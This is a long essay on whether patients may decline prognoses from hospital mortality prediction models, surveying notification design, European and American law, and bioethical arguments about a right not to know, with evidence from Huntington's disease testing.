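Clinicians may also want to mention an algorithm for their own benefit. One of the oncologists whom Krishnamurthy and colleagues interviewed would have liked a prediction to help explain to families why it was reasonable not to offer chemotherapy. A clinician in British Columbia thought that citing an algorithm could show a family that the doctor wasn't dismissing their religious beliefs or trying to free up a bed. Citing one could make a painful conversation less personal, but it could also make the doctor's recommendation harder to question. If a prediction prompted the conversation, it would be unfair for the doctor to mention it only when it helps persuade the family.

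### When a notice is itself a prognosis

Telling patients that the model flagged them gives them an estimate even if the figure is left out, so it doesn't respect those who want to know about the model but not hear its prediction.

The validation figures from Stanford's medical wards show how much a flag can reveal. About 24% of all patients and 60% of flagged patients died within a year. Patients without a flag made up 77% of the total, so their death rate was about 13%:

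(0.24 − 0.23 × 0.60) ÷ 0.77 ≈ 0.13

| What a patient on the ward learns | Chance of dying within a year |
|---|---|
| The hospital runs the model on everyone | 24% |
| The model flagged her | 60% |
| The model did not flag her | 13% |

A patient learns much less from the flag if she already knows she is very ill. A woman whose cancer has spread to her liver and bones may have guessed most of what it means. The flag would shock someone like the hypothetical Helen, who expects to recover from an infection and go home.

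A flag means something milder at Penn, where most high-risk patients had a predicted chance above 50% of being alive in six months. Wang's sentence about a computer predicting death within a year would therefore mislead most of them. A doctor could more accurately say that the software looks for people whose risk is higher than usual, but that would still give some information about her risk to a patient who wanted none.

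The same problem arises if staff wait until the model has flagged patients and then ask only those patients for permission. If staff instead promise to tell every flagged patient, a patient who hears nothing learns that she wasn't flagged and that her risk is about 13%.

Keeping quiet about the software doesn't fully protect her either, because patients can infer a poor prognosis from the conversation itself. In *Attitudes to earlier advance care planning*, an interview study in general practice, a very fit man in his seventies imagined a patient seeing a form for recording emergency care wishes and thinking, "my God, they think I'm gonna die", even though no algorithm was involved. A doctor who opens by asking what matters to the patient may still frighten someone who wonders why the doctor is asking now.

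### Telling everyone or telling flagged patients

A hospital could instead tell every patient at admission that it uses such a model. The notice would reveal nothing about any one patient's risk, and it would come early enough for patients to say what they wanted.

| | Notice to everyone at admission | Notice after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| What it tells a patient about her own risk | Nothing | That it is higher than most patients' |
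| Whether she can refuse the score | Yes, if the hospital allows it | No, the model has already run |
| Whether she can refuse the result | Yes, before anyone knows it | Only the details |
| What she can ask | How the model works and whether to hear its result | Why it flagged her and how often it is wrong |
| Main drawback | She may not read it or may be too ill to | It may be news she never wanted |

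Notifying patients after a flag has the advantage of reaching those whom the prediction affects, when they can question it. Cohen suggested on WBUR that patients who hear about an AI prediction should ask who developed the model, what evidence supports it, and whether it was trained on patients like them. Few people would think to ask these questions at admission about a model that might never flag them. Notifying patients after a flag is clearly better for those who want every detail.

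General notice is much safer for patients who prefer not to know, but it can change how they interpret a conversation with a doctor. If the notice says that software identifies people who may be near the end of life and prompts staff to talk with them, a patient whose doctor asks about her wishes may conclude that the software picked her. Without the notice, she might have thought the conversation was routine.

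The strength of that inference depends on how many unflagged patients have the same conversation. In the Penn trial, about 60% of the conversations after the reminders began were with patients the model had not flagged as high risk, so a patient who assumed that a conversation meant a flag would have been wrong more often than right. On a ward where staff talked only with flagged patients, she would always be right. Offering the conversation more widely therefore gives flagged patients some privacy and also reaches people the model misses, like the 56 patients in Boston.

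Asking patients whether they want to hear a prediction is easiest when a clinic uses the model for everyone with the same serious diagnosis. If neurosurgeons ran the glioblastoma model on all their patients with the disease, telling a patient about it would reveal nothing she couldn't infer from her diagnosis. The neurosurgeon could then ask whether she wanted to hear the prediction without hinting at what it was. Asking is harder when a model flags only some patients, because the question could reveal that a patient had been flagged.

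Most people sign admission papers without reading them closely, so a notice alone isn't enough. The hospital would also need to ask each patient how much they want to know about the future, and record the answer where staff would see it next to any flag. If a patient has said she doesn't want estimates, the doctor can still ask who should speak for her if she becomes too ill, without mentioning the prediction. If she hasn't answered, the doctor should first ask how much she wants to know.

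Timing is the main practical problem. Stanford's model scores patients within 24 hours of admission, when many are in pain, confused or waiting for a diagnosis. The software could hold back the flag until someone has recorded the patient's information preferences, but this would delay help for the sickest patients, who are often the least able to answer. Staff could ask beforehand in cancer clinics and for planned admissions. For emergencies, it would make more sense to send the flag without waiting and have the doctor ask about information preferences first.

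A right to refuse the score itself would be harder to use well, because a patient who opts out to avoid a prognosis would also lose the reminder that might lead a doctor to ask about her wishes, which she may have been happy to discuss. Most people who prefer not to know would probably be better served if the hospital ran the model and didn't tell them the result. But some object to the calculation itself, or don't want every doctor who opens their record to see the score, and only an opt-out from the score would meet their wishes.

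However careful the notice is, some patients will ask whether a computer prompted the doctor's visit. The doctor can say that the hospital uses software to help decide whom to talk with, that it is often wrong about individuals, and that she can explain what it predicted or leave that out. She doesn't need to give a partial answer like the one in the Tennessee nurses' script. The patient learns about the flag only because they asked, and they can still decline to hear the prediction.

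## Laws and professional rules on declining medical information

Several legal and professional rules let a patient decline to hear a prognosis, and they are clearer in Europe than in the United States. Nearly all of them depend on the patient speaking up, which is a problem with mortality prediction models because patients rarely know that a prediction exists. Rules that let a patient refuse the scoring itself are much harder to find.

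### The European treaty

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), known as the Oviedo Convention, has the most direct wording on declining medical information. Article 10 gives everyone the right to know any information collected about their health, but adds that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed". The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, and the treaty binds only countries that have ratified it, which Germany and the UK have not.

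Article 10 very probably protects a patient's wish not to hear their predicted risk of dying within a year. The article refers to "collected" information, whereas a hospital calculates a risk from blood results and other data it has collected. However, the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* on the treaty lists prognosis among the kinds of information that Article 10 covers, and a predicted risk of death is a kind of prognosis.

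Article 10 doesn't require patients to put a wish not to know in writing or give a reason for it. Declining information doesn't invalidate consent to treatment or remove the need for it. The *Explanatory Report* gives the example of a man who agrees to the removal of a cyst but doesn't want to know what it is. By the same reasoning, a woman could validly consent to chemotherapy without hearing how long she is likely to live.

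National law may restrict the right not to know in exceptional cases, either in the patient's own interest or to protect other people. The Council of Europe gives the example of someone with a predisposition to a disease, who may be able to take preventive measures only if they know about it. A predicted death is different because the patient usually can't prevent it. She can also do much of the planning for her care without an estimate, though a hospital might argue that she needs one.

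The example given for protecting others is a disease the patient could pass on. Relatives who want to prepare for a death also have an interest in knowing, but a weaker one than people at risk of infection have. The treaty leaves countries to balance these interests in their own laws.

The *Explanatory Report* mentions "a prognosis of death" as a reason for restricting the right to know. A country may let a doctor withhold such a prognosis, whether or not the patient wants to hear it, if the doctor thinks that hearing it immediately could seriously worsen the patient's condition.

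The treaty is less clear about whether a hospital needs consent to calculate a patient's score. Article 5 requires free and informed consent to any "intervention in the health field", and a calculation from existing records may or may not count as one. If it does, consent could be implied, as it is for many routine medical acts. But implied consent depends on the patient being sufficiently informed, and a hospital that never mentions its model would struggle to meet that condition.

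Mirshekari and Zargari (2025), in *Critically Rethinking the Right Not to Know*, describe the right as legally unclear and inconsistently enforced. They identify two international instruments that recognise it: the Oviedo Convention and a UNESCO declaration that covers only genetic tests.

### An explicit request

The World Medical Association, an international body that represents doctors, adopted the *Declaration of Lisbon on the Rights of the Patient* in 1981 and reaffirmed it in 2015. The declaration gives patients the right not to be informed, but only "on his/her explicit request". The only exception is for protecting another person's life. This exception is narrower than those in the Oviedo Convention, but the declaration is a statement of professional ethics, so patients can't sue under it.

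Patients may also choose who, if anyone, should hear the information on their behalf. The 83-year-old woman in the Sydney survey didn't want all the details but said her children did. She could ask her doctor to tell them, but the doctor couldn't make that choice for her.

Another principle in the declaration allows a competent adult to refuse any diagnostic procedure and states that she should understand the purpose of any test. If a mortality score counts as a diagnostic procedure, she could refuse it. But the score doesn't diagnose anything and needs no new sample or scan, so a hospital could reasonably argue that the principle doesn't apply.

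The other principle is that, without the patient's explicit consent, staff should share information with other health care providers only on a strict "need to know" basis. On Stanford's medical wards, the whole team could see the mark for a high predicted risk. Stanford could argue that a therapist who might start the conversation needs to know whom to approach, but this argument is weaker for staff who will never have that conversation.

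### Waivers in Germany

Under the German Civil Code's *Service contract and similar contracts*, a doctor must explain everything relevant to the treatment, including the diagnosis and how the patient's health is likely to develop. The doctor doesn't have to do so if the patient "has explicitly waived being informed".

A separate section covers the information a patient needs before consenting to a procedure, such as its risks and chances of success, and she can waive that too. Because the two duties are separate, she could decline to hear how her illness is likely to develop, including any estimate of survival, and still ask for a full explanation of an operation.

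The law treats a patient's waiver of medical information as exceptional, and hospitals want proof of it. Uniklinik Freiburg's *Provision of information before treatment measures* (2022), an information sheet from a German university hospital, recommends that the patient tell two employees if possible. The doctor records the waiver in the patient's file, and the other employee confirms it as a witness. According to *The right to information and informed consent*, a page on the German government's health portal, a doctor will probably ask the patient to confirm the waiver in writing.

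These formalities mainly protect the hospital from a complaint that nobody explained the treatment. They could also help a patient who prefers not to know, because the next doctor can read her decision. At most American hospitals that use mortality models, there is no sign that staff record such a decision where it would appear beside the model's flag.

According to the Freiburg sheet, a consent conversation doesn't expire, but if weeks or months pass before the procedure, staff must check whether the patient's health has changed. If it has, the patient may need a new conversation. Information preferences also change, so hospitals could recheck them in the same way.

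A patient can't explicitly waive her right to hear a software prediction she doesn't know exists. But she can tell her doctor that she doesn't want to discuss how long she may live, and that should cover any estimate, whether a person or a program produced it.

### The minimum a British patient must hear

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, is more reluctant to let patients decline all information. Under its guidance *Treatment and care towards the end of life*, a doctor should try to find out why a patient doesn't want information about her options. If she still doesn't want to know about her condition or treatment in detail, the doctor should respect her wishes "as far as possible".

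Consent to treatment limits how much information a patient can decline. The doctor must explain why the patient needs at least basic information, such as what a treatment aims to achieve, what it involves and whether it has serious risks. Survival time isn't listed, so a patient could decline an estimate of it and still give valid consent.

In practice, it can be hard to explain a treatment without revealing something about the prognosis. A doctor who says that chemotherapy aims to slow a cancer also tells the patient that the treatment probably won't cure her. This is less specific than an estimate of survival in months, but some patients would rather not hear it either.

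If the patient refuses even the basic information, the doctor has to judge whether her consent is valid. It is more likely to be valid if the treatment is well established and there is reason to believe she wants to be treated. The doctor must record that she declined the information and tell her that she can change her mind at any time.

Doctors have much less freedom to withhold information on their own initiative. According to the GMC's *Decision making and consent*, the information a patient wants or needs for a decision usually includes the prognosis. A doctor may withhold necessary information only in very exceptional circumstances, when sharing it would cause serious harm, which means more than upsetting the patient. Doctors also shouldn't rely on assumptions about what a patient wants to know. This is good advice, because the Dutch doctors' guesses were barely better than chance.

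The rules for British doctors don't settle whether a patient may refuse a mortality score, and they don't make a model's flag a reason to give a prognosis. The General Medical Council (GMC) warns that it can be difficult to estimate when someone is approaching the end of life, and tells doctors to allow for a range of possibilities.

| Rule | How a patient declines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Oviedo Convention | By expressing a wish, in no set form | National law may make exceptions for her own interest or to protect others |
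| Declaration of Lisbon | By explicit request | Protection of another person's life |
| German Civil Code | By explicit waiver | The law treats the waiver as exceptional |
| GMC guidance | By telling the doctor, who should ask why | She usually needs basic information to consent to treatment |

### Arato v. Avedon

American law has developed mainly through disputes over what doctors must tell patients, rather than what information patients may decline. In *Arato v. Avedon* (1993), for example, the California Supreme Court considered a doctor's duty to disclose life expectancy.

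In July 1980, a surgeon removing the failing kidney of Miklos Arato, a 42-year-old electrical contractor, found a tumour on his pancreas and cut it out. It turned out to be cancerous. At his first visit to the oncologists, Arato filled in a questionnaire with about 150 questions. One asked whether he wished to be told the truth about his condition or wanted the doctor to "bear the burden" for him, and he ticked the box for the truth.

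The oncologists recommended chemotherapy with radiation, which had shown promise in experimental trials. They testified that they told Arato and his wife that most people with pancreatic cancer die of it, that he was at serious risk of a recurrence, and that a recurrence would be incurable. They also told him that the treatment was unproven in cases like his and that he could decline it. But they gave him no survival statistics. The cancer returned the following spring, and he died in July 1981, about a year after the operation.

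Arato's wife and children sued. They argued that only 5 to 10% of people with pancreatic cancer live for five years, and that if he had known this, he would have declined the treatment, spent his last months at peace with his family, and put his affairs in order. Instead, they said, his contracting business failed and the family had large property and tax losses.

The doctors gave several reasons for their silence. The surgeon thought Arato was too anxious to hear the figures. Melvin Avedon, Arato's chief oncologist, believed that such patients "wanted to be told the truth, but did not want a cold shower". The doctors also testified that statistics had little predictive value for an individual, and that in more than 70 visits neither Arato nor his wife had asked about his life expectancy. Avedon said he had given them chances to ask, and took their not asking to mean that Arato had heard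 as much as he wanted.

The jury found that the doctors had disclosed everything relevant to the decision. A divided appeal court disagreed and ordered a new trial. It thought that telling a patient his cancer might come back and be incurable was "meaningless" without some idea of how deadly that kind of cancer was, and that doctors had a duty to give him figures so that he could protect his family from financial loss.

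The California Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. The judges thought it unwise to require doctors, as a matter of law, to disclose any particular kind of information, because patients and their circumstances vary. They said a jury should decide from the whole context whether a doctor disclosed enough for the patient to make an informed decision about treatment. Expert witnesses could testify about whether doctors normally disclosed survival statistics. The court also held that the duty to obtain informed consent doesn't extend to a patient's nonmedical interests, such as his business.

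The ruling in Arato v. Avedon did not give patients a right to refuse a survival estimate. Arato's doctors could have given him the figures against his wishes without breaking any rule the court laid down. The ruling protects a patient who prefers not to know only if the doctor correctly guesses that preference and chooses to respect it.

The guess could easily have been wrong. Arato had asked in writing for the truth, and he might have asked no question in 70 visits because he was avoiding the subject, or because he trusted his doctors to raise it if it mattered. His questionnaire didn't help much because it only let him choose between being told the truth and being protected from it by his doctor. Like Penn's later one, it had no separate question about survival.

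Mortality prediction models weaken one of the doctors' arguments, that statistics for everyone with pancreatic cancer may fit a particular patient badly, because a model's estimate uses the patient's own age, test results and diagnoses. A family could argue today that the doctor had an estimate for that patient and withheld it. The doctor could still reply that the estimate was unreliable. On Stanford's wards, 40% of the patients the model flagged were alive a year later. A jury would have to decide whether such a prediction was material to the decision about treatment.

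The judges also cited an earlier ruling, *Moore*, that a doctor must disclose personal research or economic interests that may affect their judgement. This could matter where hospitals save money when patients choose less treatment. If a doctor's own pay depended on those savings, a Californian patient would have a good argument that the doctor should tell her before a conversation that might lead her to stop treatment. It is less clear that a saving for the hospital alone would count as the doctor's personal interest.

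### Offers required by law

In New York State, *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2997-C* applies when a patient is diagnosed with a terminal illness. The doctor or nurse practitioner in charge must offer information and counselling about palliative care and end-of-life options, including the prognosis, risks and benefits of each option. A clinician who is unwilling to do this, or doesn't feel qualified, must find someone else who will. A related section, *N.Y. Public Health § 2997-D*, covers palliative care support in hospitals, nursing homes and other institutions.

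*New York's Palliative Care Information Act* (2010), by Compassion & Choices, the campaign group behind the bill, explains that patients may accept or decline an offer of information but no longer have to start the conversation themselves. The law also requires the information to be "appropriate", which it defines partly by the patient's reasonably known wishes and beliefs. A doctor who knows that a patient doesn't want to hear about survival therefore has a legal reason to leave it out.

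A model's flag alone would not usually trigger the duty. The law defines a terminal illness as one that can reasonably be expected to cause death within six months, whether or not the patient has treatment. Most of the patients flagged at Penn were likely to live longer than that. A flag is also not a diagnosis, but it could lead a doctor to reassess a patient's illness and conclude that it is terminal. The doctor would then have to make the offer.

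The offer can also reveal the prognosis. If a doctor explains that the law requires this conversation with people expected to die within six months, the patient hears the estimate before she can decline it. Doctors can avoid this by offering the same information to everyone with a serious illness. The law sets a minimum, so it doesn't stop them from making the offer earlier.

Section 442.5 of California's Health and Safety Code requires a provider who diagnoses a terminal illness to tell the patient that she has a right to comprehensive information and counselling about end-of-life options, and to provide it if she asks. This gives her one more chance to decline than she would have in New York, where the clinician offers the information without waiting for a request. The difference is small in practice, because a patient who hears about a right that belongs to terminally ill people can guess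 her prognosis.

Neither law lets a patient refuse the doctor's first offer of information. If a patient asks her doctor at the start of her illness never to raise the subject, New York's reference to known wishes gives the doctor some room to respect that. But the reference describes which information to offer and doesn't clearly remove the duty to offer it.

### Finding the score in a medical record

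The rules above let patients decline information, but other rules give them access to their records, where they may come across a prediction their doctor did not mention. In Germany, patients can inspect their complete medical records on request. The German Civil Code lets a doctor refuse on considerable therapeutic grounds or to protect someone else's rights, but the doctor must give reasons.

A patient who has to ask for her record is unlikely to see a mortality score by accident, but she might find one if she requests the whole file for a second opinion. A hospital that has recorded a waiver could warn her before handing over the file, or ask whether she wants the score left out.

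American patients are more likely to see medical information they would rather not know, because many hospitals post results and notes to a patient portal, a secure website or app, as soon as they are ready. The 21st Century Cures Act, a federal law from 2016, led to rules against "information blocking" that began to apply in 2021. A hospital may break these rules if it delays a patient's access to her electronic health information without a good reason.

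The rules' exception for preventing harm is narrow. Clinicians can generally withhold a patient's own information from her only if they expect sharing it to endanger someone's life or physical safety, and distress isn't enough. A separate exception is more useful to people who prefer not to know, because it lets a hospital respect a patient's request not to share information with her. However, she has to think of asking before the result appears.

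Whether a mortality score appears in the patient portal depends largely on how the hospital has set up its software. Staff may be able to see a score that the portal doesn't show. The patient may still have a right to obtain it, because the access rules cover records that a hospital uses to make decisions about her. A score used to decide which patients doctors talk with is arguably such a record.

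Doctors' notes are a more likely source of accidental disclosure. A doctor might write that a model flagged a patient as high risk, and the patient could read this at home before anyone has spoken to her. Even a note titled "serious illness conversation" could alarm her if she thought the appointment was routine. Hospitals could reduce this risk by training doctors to leave the flag out of notes for patients who don't want estimates, but then other staff would need another way to see why the conversation took place.

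Some states, including Kentucky and Texas, delay the electronic release of certain results, such as pathology reports likely to show cancer, for about three days so that a doctor has time to phone the patient first. But these laws apply to test results, and a mortality score probably isn't one. They also don't give patients a way to decline a result, since it still appears after the delay.

### European data protection

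The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. This includes information an organisation has inferred about them as well as what they supplied, so a mortality score attached to a named patient would normally count. Patients have to ask for the copy, as they do under the German right to inspect records, so the right helps those who want to know while doing little to disturb those who don't.

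The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. A mortality model's flag that an oncologist reads and often ignores doesn't fit this description well, because the oncologist decides whether to talk with the patient.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German company's credit score could itself be an automated decision when lenders drew strongly on it. So a hospital couldn't avoid the EU's rule on automated decisions merely by having a doctor at the end of the process. An automatic referral like the one in Tennessee, which went ahead if the doctor did nothing, would be closer to an automated decision than a text message at Penn. But a patient could turn down the visit, so it is doubtful that an offer of palliative care has a significant enough effect for the rule to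 apply.

The GDPR's right to object is the closest a patient has to a right to refuse the scoring. It applies when the hospital's legal basis for using her data is a public task or its own legitimate interests. She can then ask the hospital to stop, and it must do so unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If the hospital relies on another legal basis, she may not have this right. To object, she must also know that the model exists. The GDPR's separate requirement that organisations explain how they use personal data should make this more likely.

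### Rules about AI

Lawmakers have given more attention to telling patients about AI than to letting them refuse it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, a report for the Council of Europe, Mittelstadt (2021) concludes that an AI system that interacts directly with patients should identify itself as artificial. He finds it harder to say whether doctors and hospitals should always disclose AI they use in the background. Mortality prediction models fall into this second group because patients never deal with them directly.

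Mittelstadt also recommends a public register of medical AI systems. Anyone could then look up whether a hospital runs a mortality prediction model, but few patients would, so patients would still need a notice at admission.

Texas requires more disclosure of AI use in health care than most American states. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires a provider who uses AI in relation to a health care service or treatment to tell the patient. The provider must normally do this by the day of the service, but has more time in an emergency. Another Texas law, from 2025, requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations about treatment based on the patient's record.

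It isn't clear that either law covers a mortality flag. The disclosure in the 2026 act is modelled on a notice for people who interact with an AI system, and flagged patients don't interact with one. The 2025 law is about diagnosis, and a flag is a recommendation to have a conversation rather than a recommendation of a diagnosis or a drug. A cautious hospital would probably disclose its use of the model anyway.

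A Texas hospital would still have to decide which patients to tell about its use of AI. If it counts scoring as a use of AI, it must tell every patient it scores. If it decides that AI played a part only in the care of flagged patients, it has to tell only those patients. Both readings seem possible, but only the first protects people who prefer not to know, because under the second, patients who are told could infer that they were flagged. Neither Texas law gives patients a right to refuse the scoring.

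Federal rules mostly concern other people's duties:

- **Information for clinicians.** A 2024 health department rule on certified record software required developers to give users details of the predictive tools they supply, such as how they were tested. A doctor could use this to answer a patient's questions, but the rule didn't require anyone to tell the patient.
- **Discrimination.** Another 2024 rule, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, required providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk of discrimination from tools that support decisions about care. This matters for the unequal accuracy that some validation studies found.
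- **Medical devices.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. Under the Cures Act, software can fall outside that regulation if, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

These could make a prediction more accurate or fairer, but they don't give a patient who wants to avoid it any say in whether the hospital makes it or who hears it.

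The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties such as risk management and human oversight on the makers and users of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and software for emergency triage. These duties phase in over several years. For some listed uses, people must also be told that a high-risk system is involved and can ask for an explanation of a decision. A mortality prediction model might be high-risk because it is a medical device but fall outside those listed uses, in which case its patients would not be entitled to an explanation under this rule.

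The act may also not cover simpler tools that affect patients in the same way. The draft Mittelstadt quotes covered statistical approaches and systems based on fixed logic, but the final version is narrower and isn't meant to cover systems that only follow rules written by people. Tennessee's points score might therefore fall outside it, even though a nurse's call prompted by the score would be just as unexpected for the patient as one prompted by a machine learning model.

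The table shows what a patient could refuse under each set of rules. "Notice" here means being told that a hospital uses a model or that the model has flagged her.

| Rule | Refuse the scoring? | Refuse the notice? | Refuse the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oviedo Convention | Unclear | Probably, if it reveals her risk | Yes |
| Declaration of Lisbon | Only if a score is a diagnostic procedure | Probably, if it reveals her risk | Yes, by explicit request |
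| German Civil Code | Not covered | Probably, if it reveals her risk | Yes, by explicit waiver |
| GMC guidance | Not covered | Not covered | Usually |
| *Arato v. Avedon* | No | No | No, but the doctor may stay silent |
| New York and California offers | No | No, the clinician must raise the subject | Yes |
| US record-access rules | No | Not covered | Yes, if she asks before release |
| GDPR | Sometimes, by objecting | No | She need not request it |
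| Texas AI laws | No | No | Not covered |
| US federal rules on decision support | No | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Not covered |

The middle column matters most when a hospital tells only flagged patients about its model. Under the European rules, a patient who has refused to hear a prognosis could argue that this notice is itself health information and that her refusal covers it. The Texas laws have no exception for patients who refuse a prognosis.

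## Arguments about a right not to know, and the evidence from genetic testing

Several laws let a patient decline a prognosis, but philosophers disagree about whether she has a moral right to do so. Most of them have argued about genetic tests, which can predict an illness in healthy people decades in advance. The main objection is that people can't run their own lives without the relevant facts. This objection is weaker than it sounds, but it is stronger for someone who may have only months to live.

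### The case for the right

*The right not to know* (Davies and Savulescu, 2021) describes a case from the bioethicist Roberto Andorno, who defends a right not to know. Researchers offer to tell Peter, a participant in their study, whether he has mutations that may cause Alzheimer's disease, and he says no. Supporters of the right think the researchers must accept that answer, however good their reasons for wanting to tell him.

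Andorno bases the right not to know on autonomy, a person's control over her own life. A patient can refuse an operation that would help her, so it would be odd if she couldn't refuse news about her health.

Other defenders of the right argue that knowing can be harmful. Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, mentions distress, stigma and discrimination, and adds that a diagnosis may not be worth having if there is no effective cure. Critics reply that the harm is often mild and brief. A right that rests only on harm is weaker if people turn out to cope well. Some of the harm also comes from other people finding out. Davies and Savulescu cite research on women who faced assault or were driven to suicide after others discovered that they had HIV. This research is a stronger argument for confidentiality than for keeping the result from the patient.

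The legal scholar Graeme Laurie bases the right not to know on privacy. On this view, unwanted news can intrude on a person's mind even if she never said that she didn't want it. A doctor therefore needs a reason before volunteering the news to anyone, including patients who have expressed no preference. A right based on choice arguably protects only people who have made a choice.

Fessenko, in *Privacy Implications of AI-Enabled Predictive Analytics in Clinical Diagnostics*, applies the privacy argument to the prediction itself. Software infers things about a patient from other people's data, and her risk score becomes part of a "health identity" she did not help make. If that is right, a hospital can wrong a patient by scoring her even if she never hears the result. But doctors have always judged patients by their experience of other patients, so the stronger objection is that a score stays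 in the record, where many staff can see it.

### Whether autonomy requires information

The philosopher Rosamond Rhodes argued in 1998 that autonomy can't justify ignorance. She wrote that someone who declines relevant information is "choosing to leave whatever happens to chance", and argued that a right to determine one's own course can't include a right not to determine it. Tauer explains that Rhodes often considers such ignorance blameworthy, because the person could have overcome it. Takala and Häyry (2000) write in *Genetic Ignorance, Moral Obligations and Social Duties* that Rhodes draws on Kant's idea of autonomy and Aristotle's idea of friendship, so her argument also concerns what people owe to those close to them.

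In *Ignorance, information and autonomy*, Harris and Keywood (2001) give an example that applies directly to mortality predictions. If someone doesn't know that she will probably live for five more years rather than 25, many of her priorities will be wrong and some will be self-defeating. They argue that a wish for ignorance gets no special priority and has to compete on equal terms with other people's rights and interests, but they don't conclude that doctors must always force information on people.

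Bortolotti (2012), in *The relative importance of undesirable truths*, replies that a plan can be a person's own even if she lacks information that would make it more likely to succeed. She imagines a woman called Gina who wants children and doesn't know that she is infertile. Gina's plan will probably fail, but it still expresses what she values. But if Gina wanted children only because her neighbours expected it, and she had never noticed that she was happy without them, she would lack knowledge of her own mind and the plan wouldn't really be hers.

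Bortolotti also points out that people don't usually know when they will die, and nobody thinks this stops them from governing their lives. That seems a good answer to Harris and Keywood, and she gives it without claiming that the wish not to know is a right that overrides everything else.

But a failed plan is still a loss, and the loss is greater when less time is left. Gina could find out in a year or two and try something else, but a patient who puts off seeing her brother until the summer and dies in the spring can't revise her plan. This is a reason for a doctor to make sure the patient understands what she is giving up by not knowing, but it doesn't show that the doctor should tell her if she still prefers not to know.

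### Refusing information without learning it

Another objection is that the right would be hard to exercise in practice, because a person seems to need to know what a piece of information is before refusing it, and by then they already know it.

Davies and Savulescu answer this by separating decisions about information from decisions that use it. Their example is Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease that usually begins in middle age and is eventually fatal. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene. A woman in such a family can learn everything about the disease, the test and the risks of not taking it, and then decline the test. Her decision to decline is fully informed, even though it will leave her less informed when she later decides whether to have children or how long to save for.

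A hospital patient could do the same if the hospital told everyone at admission about its mortality prediction software, how often it is wrong, and which decisions its estimate might help them make.

John Stuart Mill's example of a dangerous bridge is harder to answer. Mill thought it right to stop a traveller who was about to step onto an unsafe bridge, at least for long enough to warn him, because the traveller doesn't want to fall into the river. Critics of a right not to know say that a doctor with bad news is in the same position. Davies and Savulescu reply that the doctor would have to be confident both that the patient doesn't want what will happen if she stays ignorant and that she cares more about avoiding it than about not knowing. A woman who badly wants children, and knows she couldn't bring herself to have them after a positive test, might not meet the second condition.

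They also note that medical news is rarely "now or never", whereas the traveller must be warned before crossing the bridge. This difference is less marked for a patient with weeks to live. But a warning saves the traveller, while hearing a high mortality score can't save most patients. They can still avoid some things, such as unwanted treatment or dying without a signed will, but a doctor can often warn them about those without giving an estimate of survival.

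Savulescu's position seems to have softened. In 2001 he and a co-author argued that a person needs true beliefs to choose how her life should go. Twenty years later, he and Davies argued that even people who see autonomy as a duty shouldn't demand as much information as possible, since nobody lives that way. A post from the Uehiro Centre, an Oxford ethics institute, describes the duty as one to receive sufficient information, and leaves its supporters to work out what counts as sufficient. For a seriously ill patient, a sensible minimum is whatever she needs to know for her current decision, which often won't include a survival estimate.

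Dive (2021), in *From a Right to a Preference*, argues for treating the wish not to know as a preference that doctors weigh against other considerations, rather than as a right. The choice of word may matter less for mortality predictions than for genetics, because doctors usually have less reason to override the wish. It matters most on a busy ward, where staff may find it easier to set aside a preference than a right.

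### What a patient owes other people

In genetics, the strongest objection to a right not to know is that a test result belongs partly to the family. In Bortolotti's example, Francis and his son George may both have the Huntington's gene, and George wants to know but Francis doesn't.

Suppose Francis's mother had the disease, so that his own risk is 50% and George's is 25%. If George tests positive, Francis must have the gene too. If George tests negative, Francis's risk falls to a third:

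(0.50 × 0.50) ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.33

Here 0.50 × 0.50 is the chance that Francis has the gene and didn't pass it on, and 0.75 is the chance that George tests negative. Either result will change the estimate of Francis's risk, and it may be hard to keep George's result from him.

A mortality score does not measure relatives' own risk of illness, but it can matter to them because they need time to prepare. A daughter may want to take leave from work, and a husband with dementia will need someone else to look after him. These are serious claims on the patient, but she can meet most of them without an estimate of how long she will live. For example, a single mother who knows that her illness is serious can choose a guardian for her child without knowing whether she has four months or two years left.

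Even if a patient has a duty to find something out, that doesn't necessarily entitle her doctor to enforce it. Davies imagines a man, Joe, who learns that he is infertile and plans to hide it from his wife, who wants children. Joe is behaving badly, but his doctor still has to keep his secret. Similarly, the right not to know limits what doctors and other professionals may tell a patient, even if her choice not to ask isn't admirable. The right doesn't apply to relatives, so it doesn't prevent her sister from telling her that she looks as if she's dying.

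Davies also argues that patients in a publicly funded health system can have a duty to know, because avoidable ignorance may make their illness more expensive to treat. He limits this duty to conditions that doctors can treat or mitigate. A hospital therefore can't use his argument to justify giving a dying patient an unwanted prognosis in the hope that she will choose cheaper care.

### Evidence from genetic testing

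Most people at risk of Huntington's disease choose not to be tested for it. In surveys before a test existed, more than half of those at risk typically said they would want one. Researchers identified the gene in 1993, which made a direct test possible, but far fewer people took it than the surveys had suggested. Estimates from the following years put the share who were tested at a few per cent in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, just under a fifth in Britain, and about a quarter in the Netherlands.

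Some of the others had not refused to know, but were too young, worried about insurance or kept putting off the test. Still, the gap between what people said and what they did is a reason to be cautious about surveys of patients. Some of the 69% of Dutch cancer patients who said they wanted to know their one-year risk might have hesitated if their doctor had had the figure ready. The gap may be smaller for them, though, because they were already ill and had decisions to make soon.

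Psychiatric crises are uncommon among people who do take the Huntington's test. In a 1999 worldwide survey of testing centres, 44 of the 4,527 people tested (about 1%) had attempted suicide, died by suicide or been hospitalised for psychiatric care, five of whom had died. The survey had no untested comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these events the results caused. Testing centres also usually offer counselling before and after the test, which few hospitals could provide for every patient flagged by a mortality model.

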